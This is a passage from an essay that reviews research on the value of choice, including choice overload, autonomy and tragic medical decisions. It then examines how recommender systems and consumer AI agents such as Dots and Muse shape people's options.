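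Telling people how accurate an AI is does not make them like dealing with one, though. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not offer a human adviser with the same success rate, so they could not tell whether their participants wanted to decide for themselves or preferred not to use an algorithm. The method of Freundt and colleagues could separate these motives. An experimenter could offer each person two equally good options and let either an AI or a stranger choose for them. Neither could choose badly, so if people paid more to keep the decision from the AI than from the stranger, the difference would measure their dislike of having an AI decide. The amount they paid to keep it from the stranger would show how much they wanted to avoid delegating even without AI.

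## Do people want more options or fewer?

Economists who measure the control premium keep the options the same and change who picks among them. Other researchers, mostly psychologists, let the person pick but vary the number of options. Some have found choice overload, meaning that too many options left people worse off or less likely to choose anything. This conflicts with both indirect utility and Kreps's model of flexibility, in which an extra option may be useless but never does harm.

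### Jam, chocolates and essays

The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiments on this question in 2000. In an upscale Californian grocery store, they set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60 percent of passers-by stopped when the table had 24 jams and 40 percent when it had 6. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one.

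The larger display may have drawn in curious people who never meant to buy, but that can't explain the whole difference. The percentages work out to about 12 buyers per 100 passers-by when there were 6 jams to taste, and about 2 when there were 24.

Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. According to *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010), people with 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more but also found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, against 6.3 for people with 6 to choose from. At the end, participants could take a box of chocolates instead of money as payment. In the group with 6 chocolates, 48 percent took the box, compared with 12 percent in the group with 30.

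In the essay study, some students could choose from 6 topics and others from 30. Of the students with 6 topics, 74 percent handed in an essay, compared with 60 percent of those with 30. The students with 6 topics also wrote better essays.

Iyengar and other colleagues later looked at a more serious decision, whether to join an employer's retirement plan. Among some 800,000 American employees, participation was highest in plans with fewer than 10 funds and lowest in plans with 59. The study compared existing plans rather than running an experiment, so other differences between employers may also have affected participation.

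### An average close to zero

When Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket, with 504 people instead of the original 249, the number of jams made practically no difference. Attempts to repeat the chocolate study, one with chocolates and one with jelly beans, also found no overload.

Scheibehenne and his two co-authors then collected every experiment they could find in which researchers had varied the number of options. They found 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, including many unpublished results. The smaller menus had 7 options on average and the larger ones 34. For each comparison, they calculated how much worse people did with the larger menu, in standard deviations. A positive number means overload, and a negative one means that more options were better. "Doing worse" usually meant being less satisfied with the chosen option or less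 likely to choose anything.

The mean effect was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, compared with an effect of 0.77 in the jam study. But results varied more than chance would explain, with a few large effects in both directions. Without the six highest and six lowest effects, the mean was still about zero and most of the excess variation disappeared.

An average of zero can mean that the number of options doesn't matter, or that it helps some people about as much as it harms others. Several experiments in the collection suggest the second reading, because the effect depended heavily on the circumstances:

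| Choice | Smaller and larger menu | Easier circumstances | Harder circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 4 and 16 | Clear idea of the ideal chocolate: −0.36 | No clear idea: 0.72 |
| Pencils | 6 and 30 | One attribute described: −0.12 | Six attributes: 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | Four attributes described: −0.28 | Nine attributes: 0.54 |
| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |

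The experiments are small enough that the figures' exact values mean little. Each figure comes from at most 80 people, and the figures on time pressure come from 21 people each.

Across all the experiments they collected, Scheibehenne and colleagues confirmed that people with expertise or clear prior preferences do better with more options. They found no condition that reliably produced overload. It made no difference how many options the larger menu had, whether people received what they chose, or whether the experiment took place in the United States.

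### Four conditions for overload

Five years later, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 comparisons with 7,202 participants and reached a different conclusion. They found four conditions that make overload more likely, and after accounting for these, they found that larger menus had a significant overall effect.

- Choice set complexity is how hard it is to rank the options on their merits. A long menu is easy if one option is clearly the best. It is hard if many options are attractive, or if each has some feature that the others lack.
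- Decision task difficulty depends on the circumstances of the choice, such as time pressure, the amount of information about each option, and whether the person will have to justify her decision.
- Preference uncertainty means that the person doesn't know what she wants, often because the options are unfamiliar.
- The decision goal matters because some people want to decide with as little effort as possible. Someone who has to pick a camera must weigh one feature against another, while someone who is only browsing can enjoy the variety.

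All four concern how much work a choice takes, and presenting the options differently can reduce that work without removing any. Misuraca and colleagues describe an experiment in which sorting a large menu into groups reduced overload, even when the groups had uninformative labels such as A and B.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the average effect across the situations researchers had studied. That average depends partly on the mix of experiments, because many researchers set up one condition where they expected overload and another where they expected the opposite. Chernev and colleagues asked when each result occurs. Both teams agree that a person who knows what she wants can benefit from a longer menu, and Scheibehenne's team had already suggested time pressure, the amount of information and the need to justify a choice as possible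 causes of overload. The teams disagree about whether the evidence for such causes is strong enough to rely on.

### Publication bias and a moving optimum

One reason to doubt choice overload is that journals may have preferred to publish the surprising result. In the collection of 50 experiments, published effects were 0.27 standard deviations more favourable to overload than unpublished ones, after allowing for other differences between the studies. More recent experiments were also less likely to find overload.

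Statisticians can test whether published findings reflect a real effect by looking only at the significant results, which are those with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. When an effect is real, many of the significant results have p-values far below 0.05. When there is no effect and journals publish only the results that are significant by chance, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. In the collection, only two of the 13 significant overload results had a p-value below 0.01, compared with four of the seven significant results in favour of more options.

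Correcting for selective publication in this way reduces the overload effect to about 0.07 standard deviations. The margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial harm, or even a benefit, so the result doesn't rule out overload. The benefit of more options remains after the same correction.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, are more confident that overload is real. They think satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a turning point and then falls, and that the turning point varies by situation. Most experimenters compare only two menus, so their results depend on where the turning point lies. For example, an experimenter might compare 6 jams with 24 when satisfaction falls equally fast on both sides of the turning point. If the turning point is 10 jams, people will be less satisfied with 24 than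 with 6. If it is 20, they will be more satisfied with 24, and if it is 15, they will be equally satisfied with both.

Zhang and Xu show, mathematically and in simulations, that turning points that differ between experiments would produce a particular pattern of conflicting results, which other explanations are unlikely to produce. They find that pattern in the existing experiments. Their account would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no link between overload and the size of the larger menu, since 24 options can be too many in one experiment and too few in another. But because Zhang and Xu also used existing experiments, selective publication may have affected their evidence. Large new experiments with at least three menu sizes would be a better test.

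### Most people report having too few options

Experimenters decide how many options their participants get, so we can't learn from their results how often people have too many in ordinary life. Elena Reutskaja and colleagues (2022) asked about this in a survey of 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Her co-authors included Iyengar and the psychologist Barry Schwartz, who had popularised the idea of overload as "the paradox of choice".

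Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* compares how many options people had with how many they wanted for soft drinks, cars, homes, education, jobs and doctors. People reported having more options than they wanted 14 percent of the time and the ideal number 35 percent of the time. In the remaining half of cases, they reported having fewer than they wanted, which is called choice deprivation.

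Overload was common only in the United States, and even there mainly for homes and soft drinks. People reported it in 6 percent of cases in Russia and 5 percent in India. Deprivation was more strongly linked to dissatisfaction than overload was. IESE Insight's *Rethinking choice overload* notes that deprivation was most common, and did the most harm, in the choices with the most serious consequences: doctors, schools and especially jobs.

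The survey can't show that the number of options caused the dissatisfaction. Someone with three bad job offers may say she wants more options when a single excellent offer might satisfy her completely. In that case, her answer is evidence of the instrumental value of choice. People may also misjudge how many options suit them, as the shoppers who flocked to the table with 24 jams perhaps did. The survey is still a useful corrective to the experiments, which mostly involved small consumer goods that are easier to do without than a doctor.

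### One exercise, four or sixteen

Experiments that compare 6 options with 24 also don't measure the difference between having a choice and having none. Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*. They offered 652 people in Hong Kong short mental health exercises, such as mindful breathing or writing a compassionate letter to oneself. Each person saw 1, 4 or 16 exercises at random and could pick one or decline.

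| Exercises on offer | Chose to practise | Satisfaction with the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.41 |
| 4 | 51% | 4.66 |
| 16 | 56% | 4.80 |

Offering four exercises instead of one doubled the share of people who practised. The differences between offering four and offering 16 were small enough to be due to chance, so there was no sign that the extra twelve overloaded people or helped them much. Among the people who chose an exercise, those with more options did not like it better, engage with it more or feel more improvement.

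In Yeung and colleagues' study, people with more symptoms of anxiety tended to be more satisfied with their exercise, and to report more improvement, when they had 16 to choose from. The researchers had expected a long menu to overwhelm anxious people. They call their evidence tentative and suggest that distressed people need relief more and so gain more from a better chance of finding something that helps.

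Part of the benefit of having four exercises was surely instrumental. The computer drew the single exercise at random, so many people must have received one that didn't suit them. If each exercise independently had a 25 percent chance of appealing to a given person, a set of four would include at least one appealing exercise 68 percent of the time, and a set of 16 would include one 99 percent of the time. The actual increase was much smaller, probably because some people would not have done any of the exercises. A single exercise picked to suit the person might have had a much higher than 25 percent chance of appealing to them, so we can't infer from the experiment how people would respond to a good recommendation. We should also treat the satisfaction scores with some caution, because one of the two questions behind them was how people felt about the number of options.

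### When a menu is worth less than its best item

The economists Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, also measured how much people valued menus that differed in size and content. In an earlier version, *On attitude towards choice*, they describe finding the payment a person would accept for each menu, which let them compare the menu's value with that of its best item.

Le Lec and Tarroux found that people valued a menu significantly less than their favourite item from it alone, which they call choice aversion. On the standard view, people should value the two equally, and anyone who values choice for its own sake or wants flexibility should value the menu more.

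Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts that a person will value a menu less than its best item alone when another item on the menu is tempting. But there is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve temptation. Someone who gets her favourite outright doesn't have to compare it with the rest, and can't pick the wrong item by mistake.

This result can be consistent with the control premium, because the two experiments compare different things. Participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment would on average pay to choose between two lotteries, but their alternative was to let a stranger choose. A person who receives her favourite item has lost nothing to another person's judgment, and the experimenter knows it is her favourite only because she has already said what each item is worth to her. Somebody could reasonably prefer receiving her favourite item to choosing from a menu, and still prefer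 choosing from the menu to having a stranger choose for her.

The same person may want flexibility with some menus of options and avoid choice with others. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde tested this in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* and found that attitudes varied from menu to menu, depending on how the person felt about the particular options.

Longer menus can also change what people pick. In an experiment reported in *How choice proliferation affects revealed preferences*, participants chose familiar items over unfamiliar ones more often when the menu was larger, perhaps because choosing something familiar made a hard decision easier.

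### Why more options can stop a search

A long menu can put someone off even if she can ignore the options she doesn't want. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) offers an explanation based on regret. In its model, a person has to make an effort to find out what each option is like and has no idea how likely any of them is to be good. She chooses the way of searching that minimizes her worst possible regret, measured by how much better she could have done if she had known everything in advance.

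Take a viewer who has never heard of any of the films on offer. Suppose that a film she likes is worth 10 to her, any other film is worth nothing, and finding out about a film costs her 2 in effort. If there is only one film and she checks it with probability Q, there are two ways she can go wrong:

- If the film is bad, she has wasted her effort, and her average regret is 2Q.
- If it is good, she could have had 10 − 2 = 8 by checking it, so her average regret is 8(1 − Q).

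She minimizes the larger of these by setting them equal, which gives Q = 0.8 and an average regret of 1.6 either way.

With more films, the viewer can also regret looking in the wrong place. Auster and Che prove that the worst case never has more than one good film. If there were several, removing all but the easiest one to check would not affect someone who knew where to look, but it could lengthen the viewer's search or make it fail.

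Now suppose there are n films, all equally easy to check, and she either doesn't look or checks them in random order until she finds a good one. If there is none, she checks all n, so her average regret is 2nQ. If there is exactly one, she checks (n + 1)/2 films on average, which takes n + 1 off the 10 she gets from a good film and leaves her with 9 − n. Her average regret is then 8 − Q(9 − n). Setting the two regrets equal gives Q = 8/(n + 9).

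| Number of films | Probability that she starts looking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 10 or more | 0% |

With ten films, finding the only good one would cost her 11 on average, more than it is worth, so she doesn't look at all. This is true even if she is certain that one of the films is good, because she doesn't know which one.

A recommendation can help a viewer by telling her where to begin. In the model, differences in effort also give her a starting point, because she begins with whatever is easiest to check. Auster and Che show that she can even be more likely to start looking when every option takes more effort, as long as some take clearly less than others. They therefore suggest that platforms use recommendations to guide the order in which people look. Platforms can do this without removing any options, and the viewer still decides what to watch.

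Recommending more things may not work. Auster and Che cite evidence from 2025 that as an online store recommended more products, purchases first rose and then fell, largely because people became less likely to start looking. Their model predicts a similar rise and fall. Extra options give people who start looking more to find, but once the menu is long, this no longer makes up for the people who never start.

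The theory depends on the viewer being extremely cautious. An experienced viewer who expects to like one film in three has no reason to plan for only one in a hundred being good, and she can ignore the extra films. This fits the finding that people who know what they want rarely suffer from long menus. But the theory covers only whether people search and choose, so it does not explain why someone would be less satisfied with a chocolate because she picked it from 30.

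### Wanting fewer options is not wanting someone else to choose

The jam study doesn't show that people would be happier if somebody chose for them. The shoppers could only buy a jam or leave, and nobody offered to pick one for them. Those who left may have been putting the decision off, or may have decided that they didn't need any jam, but in both cases they kept the right to decide.

To test whether overload makes people want to give up the right to choose, an experimenter could offer shoppers at the larger table three options: choosing from all 24 jams, choosing from a shortlist of 6, or taking a jam that somebody else has picked. If most took the shortlist, the problem would be the length of the menu. Only those who took somebody else's pick would want someone else to choose for them. The main overload experiments compared the first two options but didn't include the third.

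A person can also want many options without wanting to choose among them. A viewer may want her flatmate to pick the film and still want the film service to have a large catalogue, because he is then more likely to find something she will enjoy.

A lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues provides some evidence that whether people want to choose is separate from how many options they want. Participants never saw more than two lotteries at a time, yet many would pay to choose and others would pay not to. People can therefore want to decide, or to avoid deciding, even when they have few options.

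## Does choosing for oneself make people better off?

People can want to choose and be no better off for having chosen. The control-premium experiments measured what people gave up to keep a decision, not whether they were happier, more motivated or wiser afterwards. Those effects depend a good deal on what the choice is about and who would otherwise make it.

### Mill's argument from practice

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill compared people's mental and moral powers to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. Someone who lets others plan her life needs only the ability to imitate, while someone who plans it herself has to observe, predict, gather and weigh information, and then have the self-control to stick to her decision. Mill admitted that a person might be guided along a good path without doing any of this, but objected that she would end up less of a person.

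The argument covers only choices without an obvious answer, like the one among Jill's first three job offers in Sugden's example. Even in these cases, Mill's benefit can conflict with the instrumental value of choice. A beginner may need to choose badly for a while to become a good judge, so an adviser who prevents every mistake might improve her results but slow her development. Whether practice at choosing improves judgement is an empirical question, and psychologists ran most of the relevant experiments to study a slightly different one.

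### What psychologists mean by autonomy

Many of those experiments draw on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (feeling close to other people). Marbell-Pierre, Grolnick and colleagues (2017) define autonomy as acting of one's own will, with a sense of being behind one's own actions.

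Autonomy is different from having many options, or even from making the choice oneself. Bao and Lam (2008) point out in *Who Makes the Choice?* that people can feel autonomous when they follow somebody else's choice, as long as they fully agree with it. People can also lack autonomy when they choose for themselves, if they want none of the options.

Researchers therefore often measure autonomy by asking people why they do something. Bao and Lam gave Hong Kong schoolchildren 20 possible reasons for doing their schoolwork, to rate from 1 to 6. The reasons fall into four groups:

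- External: "because my homeroom teacher monitors me".
- Introjected, meaning that the pressure comes from guilt or pride: the child wants classmates to think she is smart.
- Identified: she thinks that learning new things is important.
- Intrinsic: she finds learning fun.

The standard formula combines the average ratings into a Relative Autonomy Index:

RAI = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external.

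A child who rates the four groups 4, 5, 3 and 2 scores 8 + 5 − 3 − 4 = 6. One who rates them 2, 3, 4 and 6 scores 4 + 3 − 4 − 12 = −9. The index measures a child's reasons for doing schoolwork, so she can score high on work she had no part in choosing.

We can learn only a limited amount about choice from the large literature on autonomy. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed the meta-analyses of self-determination theory and concluded that they support its prediction that people have better well-being when their basic needs, including autonomy, are satisfied. But a job that a person's parents picked might satisfy her need for autonomy if she loves it, so researchers have to vary who chooses to find out what effect choosing has.

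### Motivation, performance and learning

Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, combined 41 studies that did this, dating from 1974 to 2004. In one of them, some participants picked three puzzles out of six and others had to work on three that they had not picked. Afterwards everyone had some free time, and those who had chosen their puzzles spent more of it on puzzles. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake. (It is not the same as the intrinsic value of choice. Here the activity is what people value for itself, and choosing is a means of making them value it.)

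The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better people did when they had a choice. The estimates allow the true effect to differ between studies.

| Outcome | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling competent | 8 | 0.59 | 0.34 to 0.84 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 46 | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.46 |
| Performance on the task | 13 | 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.63 |
| Effort | 13 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.56 |
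| Later learning | 14 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.21 |
| Satisfaction | 1 | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.48 |

Choice made people feel a good deal more competent, but there is no clear sign that they learned more. The learning result comes closest to testing Mill's view, and it gives that view little support. It isn't a strong test, though. Patall and colleagues included only studies that also measured motivation, so they may have missed other evidence on learning, and picking puzzles is very different from the kind of practice Mill had in mind.

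The effect on motivation is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. It averaged 0.46 in published studies and 0.26 in unpublished ones. When Patall and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown, the overall average fell by about a third.

The effect of choice also depended on the circumstances. It was 0.40 when there was no reward for doing the task, but close to zero (−0.02) when the experimenters added a reward that had nothing to do with the choice. A single choice raised motivation by 0.23, and two to four choices raised it by 0.63. The effect seemed larger for children than for adults, and largest for choices that had no bearing on the task, such as which icon to use in a maths game, though these two differences are less certain.

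That last result doesn't fit well with most accounts of why choice matters. Self-determination theorists had expected people to be most motivated by choices that reflect their values and interests, and picking an icon doesn't develop anyone's judgement. Perhaps trivial choices motivate people because they take so little effort, or because people like being asked.

Another problem is that some of the gain in motivation in these experiments could be the ordinary instrumental value of choice. In 21 of the samples, each person without a choice got exactly what somebody in the other group had picked. The tasks were therefore the same in both groups, but the choosers got what they liked and the others got what a stranger liked. A 2022 study of curiosity by Romero Verdugo and colleagues dealt with this by including people who got the option they preferred without choosing it. Curiosity was highest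 when people chose what they preferred, lower when they got it without choosing, and lowest when they got something they did not prefer. So getting what one prefers and choosing it both seem to matter, at least for curiosity. FORRT's *Choice Boosts Curiosity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful repeat of the study.

### When someone trusted chooses

Psychologists disagree about whether autonomy benefits people in every culture. According to Chen, Vansteenkiste and Beyers (2013), self-determination theorists think everyone needs autonomy, while their critics think it is a value of individualistic Western societies and does little for people elsewhere.

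The critics' best-known evidence is a pair of experiments that Iyengar and Lepper published in 1999, a year before their jam study. *What Drives Whom?* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001) describes the set-up. In the first experiment, American children either picked one of six activities or had the experimenter pick for them. In the second, they played a computer maths game and either made a few trivial choices, such as which icon to use for their game piece, or had to use what another child had picked. The experimenters also compared choices by outsiders with choices by people close to the child (her mother or classmates).

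Patall and colleagues calculated the effects separately for each group of children. A positive number means children did better when they chose for themselves.

| Outcome | Children | Own choice against an outsider's | Own choice against mother's or classmates' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time spent on the activity (first experiment) | European American | 2.58 | 2.74 |
| | Asian American | 1.15 | −1.06 |
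| Enjoyment of the game (second experiment) | European American | 1.33 | 1.74 |
| | Asian American | 1.42 | −1.07 |
| Later learning (second experiment) | European American | 1.98 | 2.12 |
| | Asian American | 1.44 | −0.66 |

The Asian American children in these experiments did much better with their own choice than with an outsider's, although people often cite the experiments as showing that choice matters less to Asian children. Unlike the other children, they did better still when their mother or classmates had chosen. The effects are implausibly large next to the average of 0.36 for motivation, and each figure comes from only about 30 children. Patall and colleagues treated several of the effects as outliers and scaled them down before averaging.

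Bao and Lam followed this up in Hong Kong. They first asked 56 children about their after-school courses, which either the child or the mother had chosen. Children who had chosen for themselves were more motivated than those whose mothers had chosen, but only among children who were not close to their mothers.

A close mother may simply know what her child likes, so Bao and Lam ran an experiment to rule out that explanation. They told 31 children that their mothers had picked a word puzzle for them, but other children had actually chosen the puzzles. Another 27 children picked their own. Choosing again raised motivation among children who were less close to their mothers (by 0.59 on a standardised scale) but not among the closest (0.07). The mothers' knowledge can't explain this, because the mothers hadn't chosen any of the puzzles. A third study, in which the choice supposedly came from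 the teacher, gave almost the same result.

These results fit self-determination theory quite well, since a child who trusts her mother may adopt the mother's choice as her own. In Bao and Lam's fourth study, which measured autonomy directly, children with more autonomy were more motivated, no matter how close they were to their teachers. But the Hong Kong results only partly confirm Iyengar and Lepper's findings, because children who were close to their mothers were as motivated by their mother's choice as by their own, not more.

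Trust did not always make up for a lack of choice. In the puzzle experiment, children who chose found 16.1 words on average and the others 13.5, and closeness to the mother did not reduce the gap. In the version with teachers, the averages were 16.7 and 12.8. Each condition consisted of a single school class, so one class may have been keener on puzzles, although Bao and Lam adjusted for the children's earlier marks in Chinese.

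Some cultural difference may remain. In *The Chinese Classroom Paradox*, Chinese children found the same behaviour by teachers less controlling than American children did. In both countries, though, children who felt close to their teacher minded it less. A related claim is that Indians are less likely to see an action as a choice when it is personal than when it involves other people, but FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?* lists a failed replication and a mixed result from a large international project. Someone's relationship with the person choosing for her seems a safer guide to how she will react than her nationality.

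### When every option is terrible

The choices so far were between pleasant or at least harmless things. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) instead studied the decision to end a newborn baby's life support. It analysed interviews with 19 parents or couples whose babies had died after that decision. The parents had made it in the nine American cases, and the doctors had made it in the ten French cases.

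The American parents often spoke of guilt. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and many seemed to be coping better. But the hospitals also differed in how much they told parents and how well they supported them, so the interviews alone cannot show that choosing caused the difference.

Botti and colleagues therefore asked American students to imagine being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. Some had to decide whether to continue treatment. Others read that the doctors had decided to stop it, either after explaining both options or without mentioning an alternative. The table compares people for whom the result was the same. All answers are on a scale from 1 to 9.

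| | Parent decided to stop | Doctors decided, explained both options | Doctors decided, mentioned no alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| Liked having (or not having) to decide | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would rather have had it the other way | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

Those who decided felt worse, even though they were more confident that the decision was right. Having the doctors decide was a relief only when the doctors explained the alternative. In the last two rows, students who had to choose hated it, yet they were less inclined to swap than those who did not have to. This is a clear case where wanting to keep a decision is poor evidence that keeping it is good for a person.

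Botti and colleagues think the pain comes from feeling that one caused the death. In another experiment, the doctors in some versions of the story said that nothing could be done except stop treatment. In those versions, choosers felt no worse than people whose doctors had decided (6.81 against 6.89). Without that statement, choosers felt about a point worse (7.42 against 6.40). This only partly supports the explanation, because the statement went with stronger negative feelings among people whose doctors had decided, as well as milder ones among choosers.

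The experiments asked students to imagine a tragedy, and they may react differently from bereaved parents. The differences found were also modest, but the results agree with the interviews. Both fit a broader pattern that Botti and colleagues draw from earlier research, in which feeling responsible for an outcome makes a good one more pleasant and a bad one more painful. If this pattern holds, the effect of choosing on happiness depends largely on how good the options are.

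### Feeling free to choose

Most consumer choices are relatively pleasant. *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that people enjoy things more when they feel they chose them freely. One reason is that after a free choice, people tend to emphasize the、merits of what they picked and the faults of what they rejected. Hernandez and Iyengar describe an experiment in which North Americans chose between two equally attractive CDs and then liked the chosen one more and the other one less. Japanese participants showed no such change. People may therefore be happier with something they chose even if they did not choose well.

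André and colleagues also report a classic experiment in a nursing home. The staff told some residents that they were responsible for their own well-being and gave them a plant to look after. They told other residents that the staff were responsible, and these residents could only say how they wanted the plant cared for. The first group became more alert and active, and their well-being improved. The experiment changed both the message and the residents' actual control, so it can't show which one helped.

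More recent work has changed only the message to shoppers. IESE Insight's *Freedom to choose makes consumers happy, and it's easy to attain* describes two experiments by Reutskaja, Barbara Fasolo and Raffaella Misuraca. In some weeks, signs in an Italian basketball shop reminded customers that they could choose as much as they wished. In an online shop for face masks, some visitors read that they were free to browse and select whatever they wanted, while others read that they should shop as they would in a real online store. In both experiments, people who saw the reminder were more satisfied. Online, they also spent relatively more time on the masks they chose and less on those they rejected.

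Customers who saw a reminder had no more options or authority than anyone else. The method is therefore cheap, but it also shows that people can feel more autonomous without becoming any freer, and a shop could presumably use the same signs even after cutting its stock in half.

André and colleagues argue that technology that predicts what people want may give them better results but make them feel less in control. They suggest, for example, that people who believe an algorithm can predict and steer them may use that belief as an excuse to give in to tempting advertisements. They call their article speculative, and it predates today's AI systems.

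Measuring people's satisfaction or sense of control would not reveal the harm that Mill feared. Someone who relies on AI advice for years might feel free and enjoy the results but still become worse at judging for themselves. To detect this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to decide with or without the advice for a long period, then take it away and compare how well both groups choose alone. Comparing them while one group still has the advice would mostly measure how good the advice is.

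## What does a system that picks the predicted best option do to a person's options?

A film service may offer thousands of films, and the viewer will never hear of most of them. A recommender first gathers candidates, such as films that people with similar viewing histories have watched. It then predicts how the viewer would respond to each one, turns the predictions into scores and ranks the films by score. She sees the top few, and whatever she does next, including ignoring them all, becomes data for later predictions.

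*A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) defines the task similarly. The inputs are a user, a moment in time, everyone's interactions with the items up to then, and any limits on which items may appear. Apart from the filters the user sets, the system has to infer what she wants from what she and other people have done.

### What the score predicts

*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) says that early recommenders mostly predicted ratings or clicks. The Netflix Prize, for example, was a competition to predict how people would rate films. As people moved to mobile phones, designers relied more on signals users give without being asked, such as clicks, purchases and time spent on an item. Sun separates content services, which typically aim for clicks and watch time, from shops and booking sites, which aim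 for purchases and revenue.

The choice of target can change which film comes first, even if every prediction is accurate. In this invented example, each film wins on one target:

| Film | Chance that she clicks | Average minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes | Predicted rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 40% | 30 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Thriller | 25% | 80 | 20 | 3 |
| Documentary | 10% | 60 | 6 | 4.5 |

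None of these targets is the same as what she wants this evening. She may click on the comedy because of its poster, keep watching the thriller to find out who did it, and give the documentary a high rating because she admires it, even though she is usually too tired to watch it. As Sun points out, a record of interactions shows what people did but not why.

A service that aimed for watch time would recommend the thriller every evening. This would be worth 6.8 to her on average, less than the 8 she would get by always watching the comedy. Predicting her watch time more accurately would not help.

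### Four degrees of intervention

A system can use its scores in ways that leave the viewer more or less to do:

- Reordering changes the sequence of the films but keeps them all on the list.
- Shortlisting shows her a few films and leaves out the rest.
- Preselecting a default starts a film unless she changes it.
- Acting for her means picking the film and carrying out the choice.

A system that fills a shortlist by score can produce a worse set of options than another selection would, a problem that doesn't arise with a single recommendation. When the viewer kept films for the evening before knowing her mood, the two that were best individually made a worse menu than the comedy and the documentary.

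Abdollahpouri and colleagues, who work at Spotify, propose a similar scale for deciding how much to delegate. At one end people choose for themselves, in the middle an agent draws up a shortlist, and at the other end the agent acts alone. They think delegation works best when a person can say in advance what she wants, the agent can check whether it has found that, and a mistake would do little harm. They would let an agent reorder printer paper but have a person and an agent choose health insurance together.

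They rate "What should I watch tonight?" as poorly suited to delegation. A mistake would do little harm, but the viewer can't specify what she wants, and an agent can't check whether she will enjoy what it picks. However, a system that predicts her mood doesn't need her to describe it, so the case against delegating this choice depends partly on how accurate the prediction is.

### Dots and Muse

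Two large companies launched agents that can act for consumers in September 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first offered its agents, called Dots, to individuals on a $100-a-month plan. On December 2 it extended them to its $20 plan, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

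Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers most features of its agent, Muse, for free. According to Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, Muse had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November. Meta launched it in Britain later that month. Meta (2026) says Muse can make suggestions unprompted, fill out forms and negotiate for its user.

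Both agents need the user's approval for every purchase. Keverenge (2026) describes this rule for Dots in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that Muse needs approval even if the user has already saved a payment method. This may reassure people who are wary of such agents. Most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026).

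For purchases, neither product quite reaches the fourth degree. The agent's proposal is more like a default that takes effect only if the user confirms it. But by the time she sees it, the agent has already chosen where to look, what to compare and what to rule out. Unless she asks for alternatives or searches for herself, her only options are to buy this item or not.

The company behind an agent may also have its own interest in what the agent chooses. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This gives Meta a reason to want people to buy things, but it isn't evidence that Muse steers them towards buying.

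### Limiting, shaping and choosing

Foster describes three ways of compromising Jill's choice of career: her society removed engineering from her options before she could choose, her village pressed her to want something else, and an official chose for her. Each of these has a counterpart in recommender systems.

A shortlist limits a viewer's options, as Jill's society limited hers. Whether this compromises the viewer's choice depends partly on whether she asked for it and can look beyond it. A viewer who asks for three comedies under 90 minutes has set the limits herself. If the service leaves out every film that earns it less money without telling the viewer, her situation is closer to Jill's.

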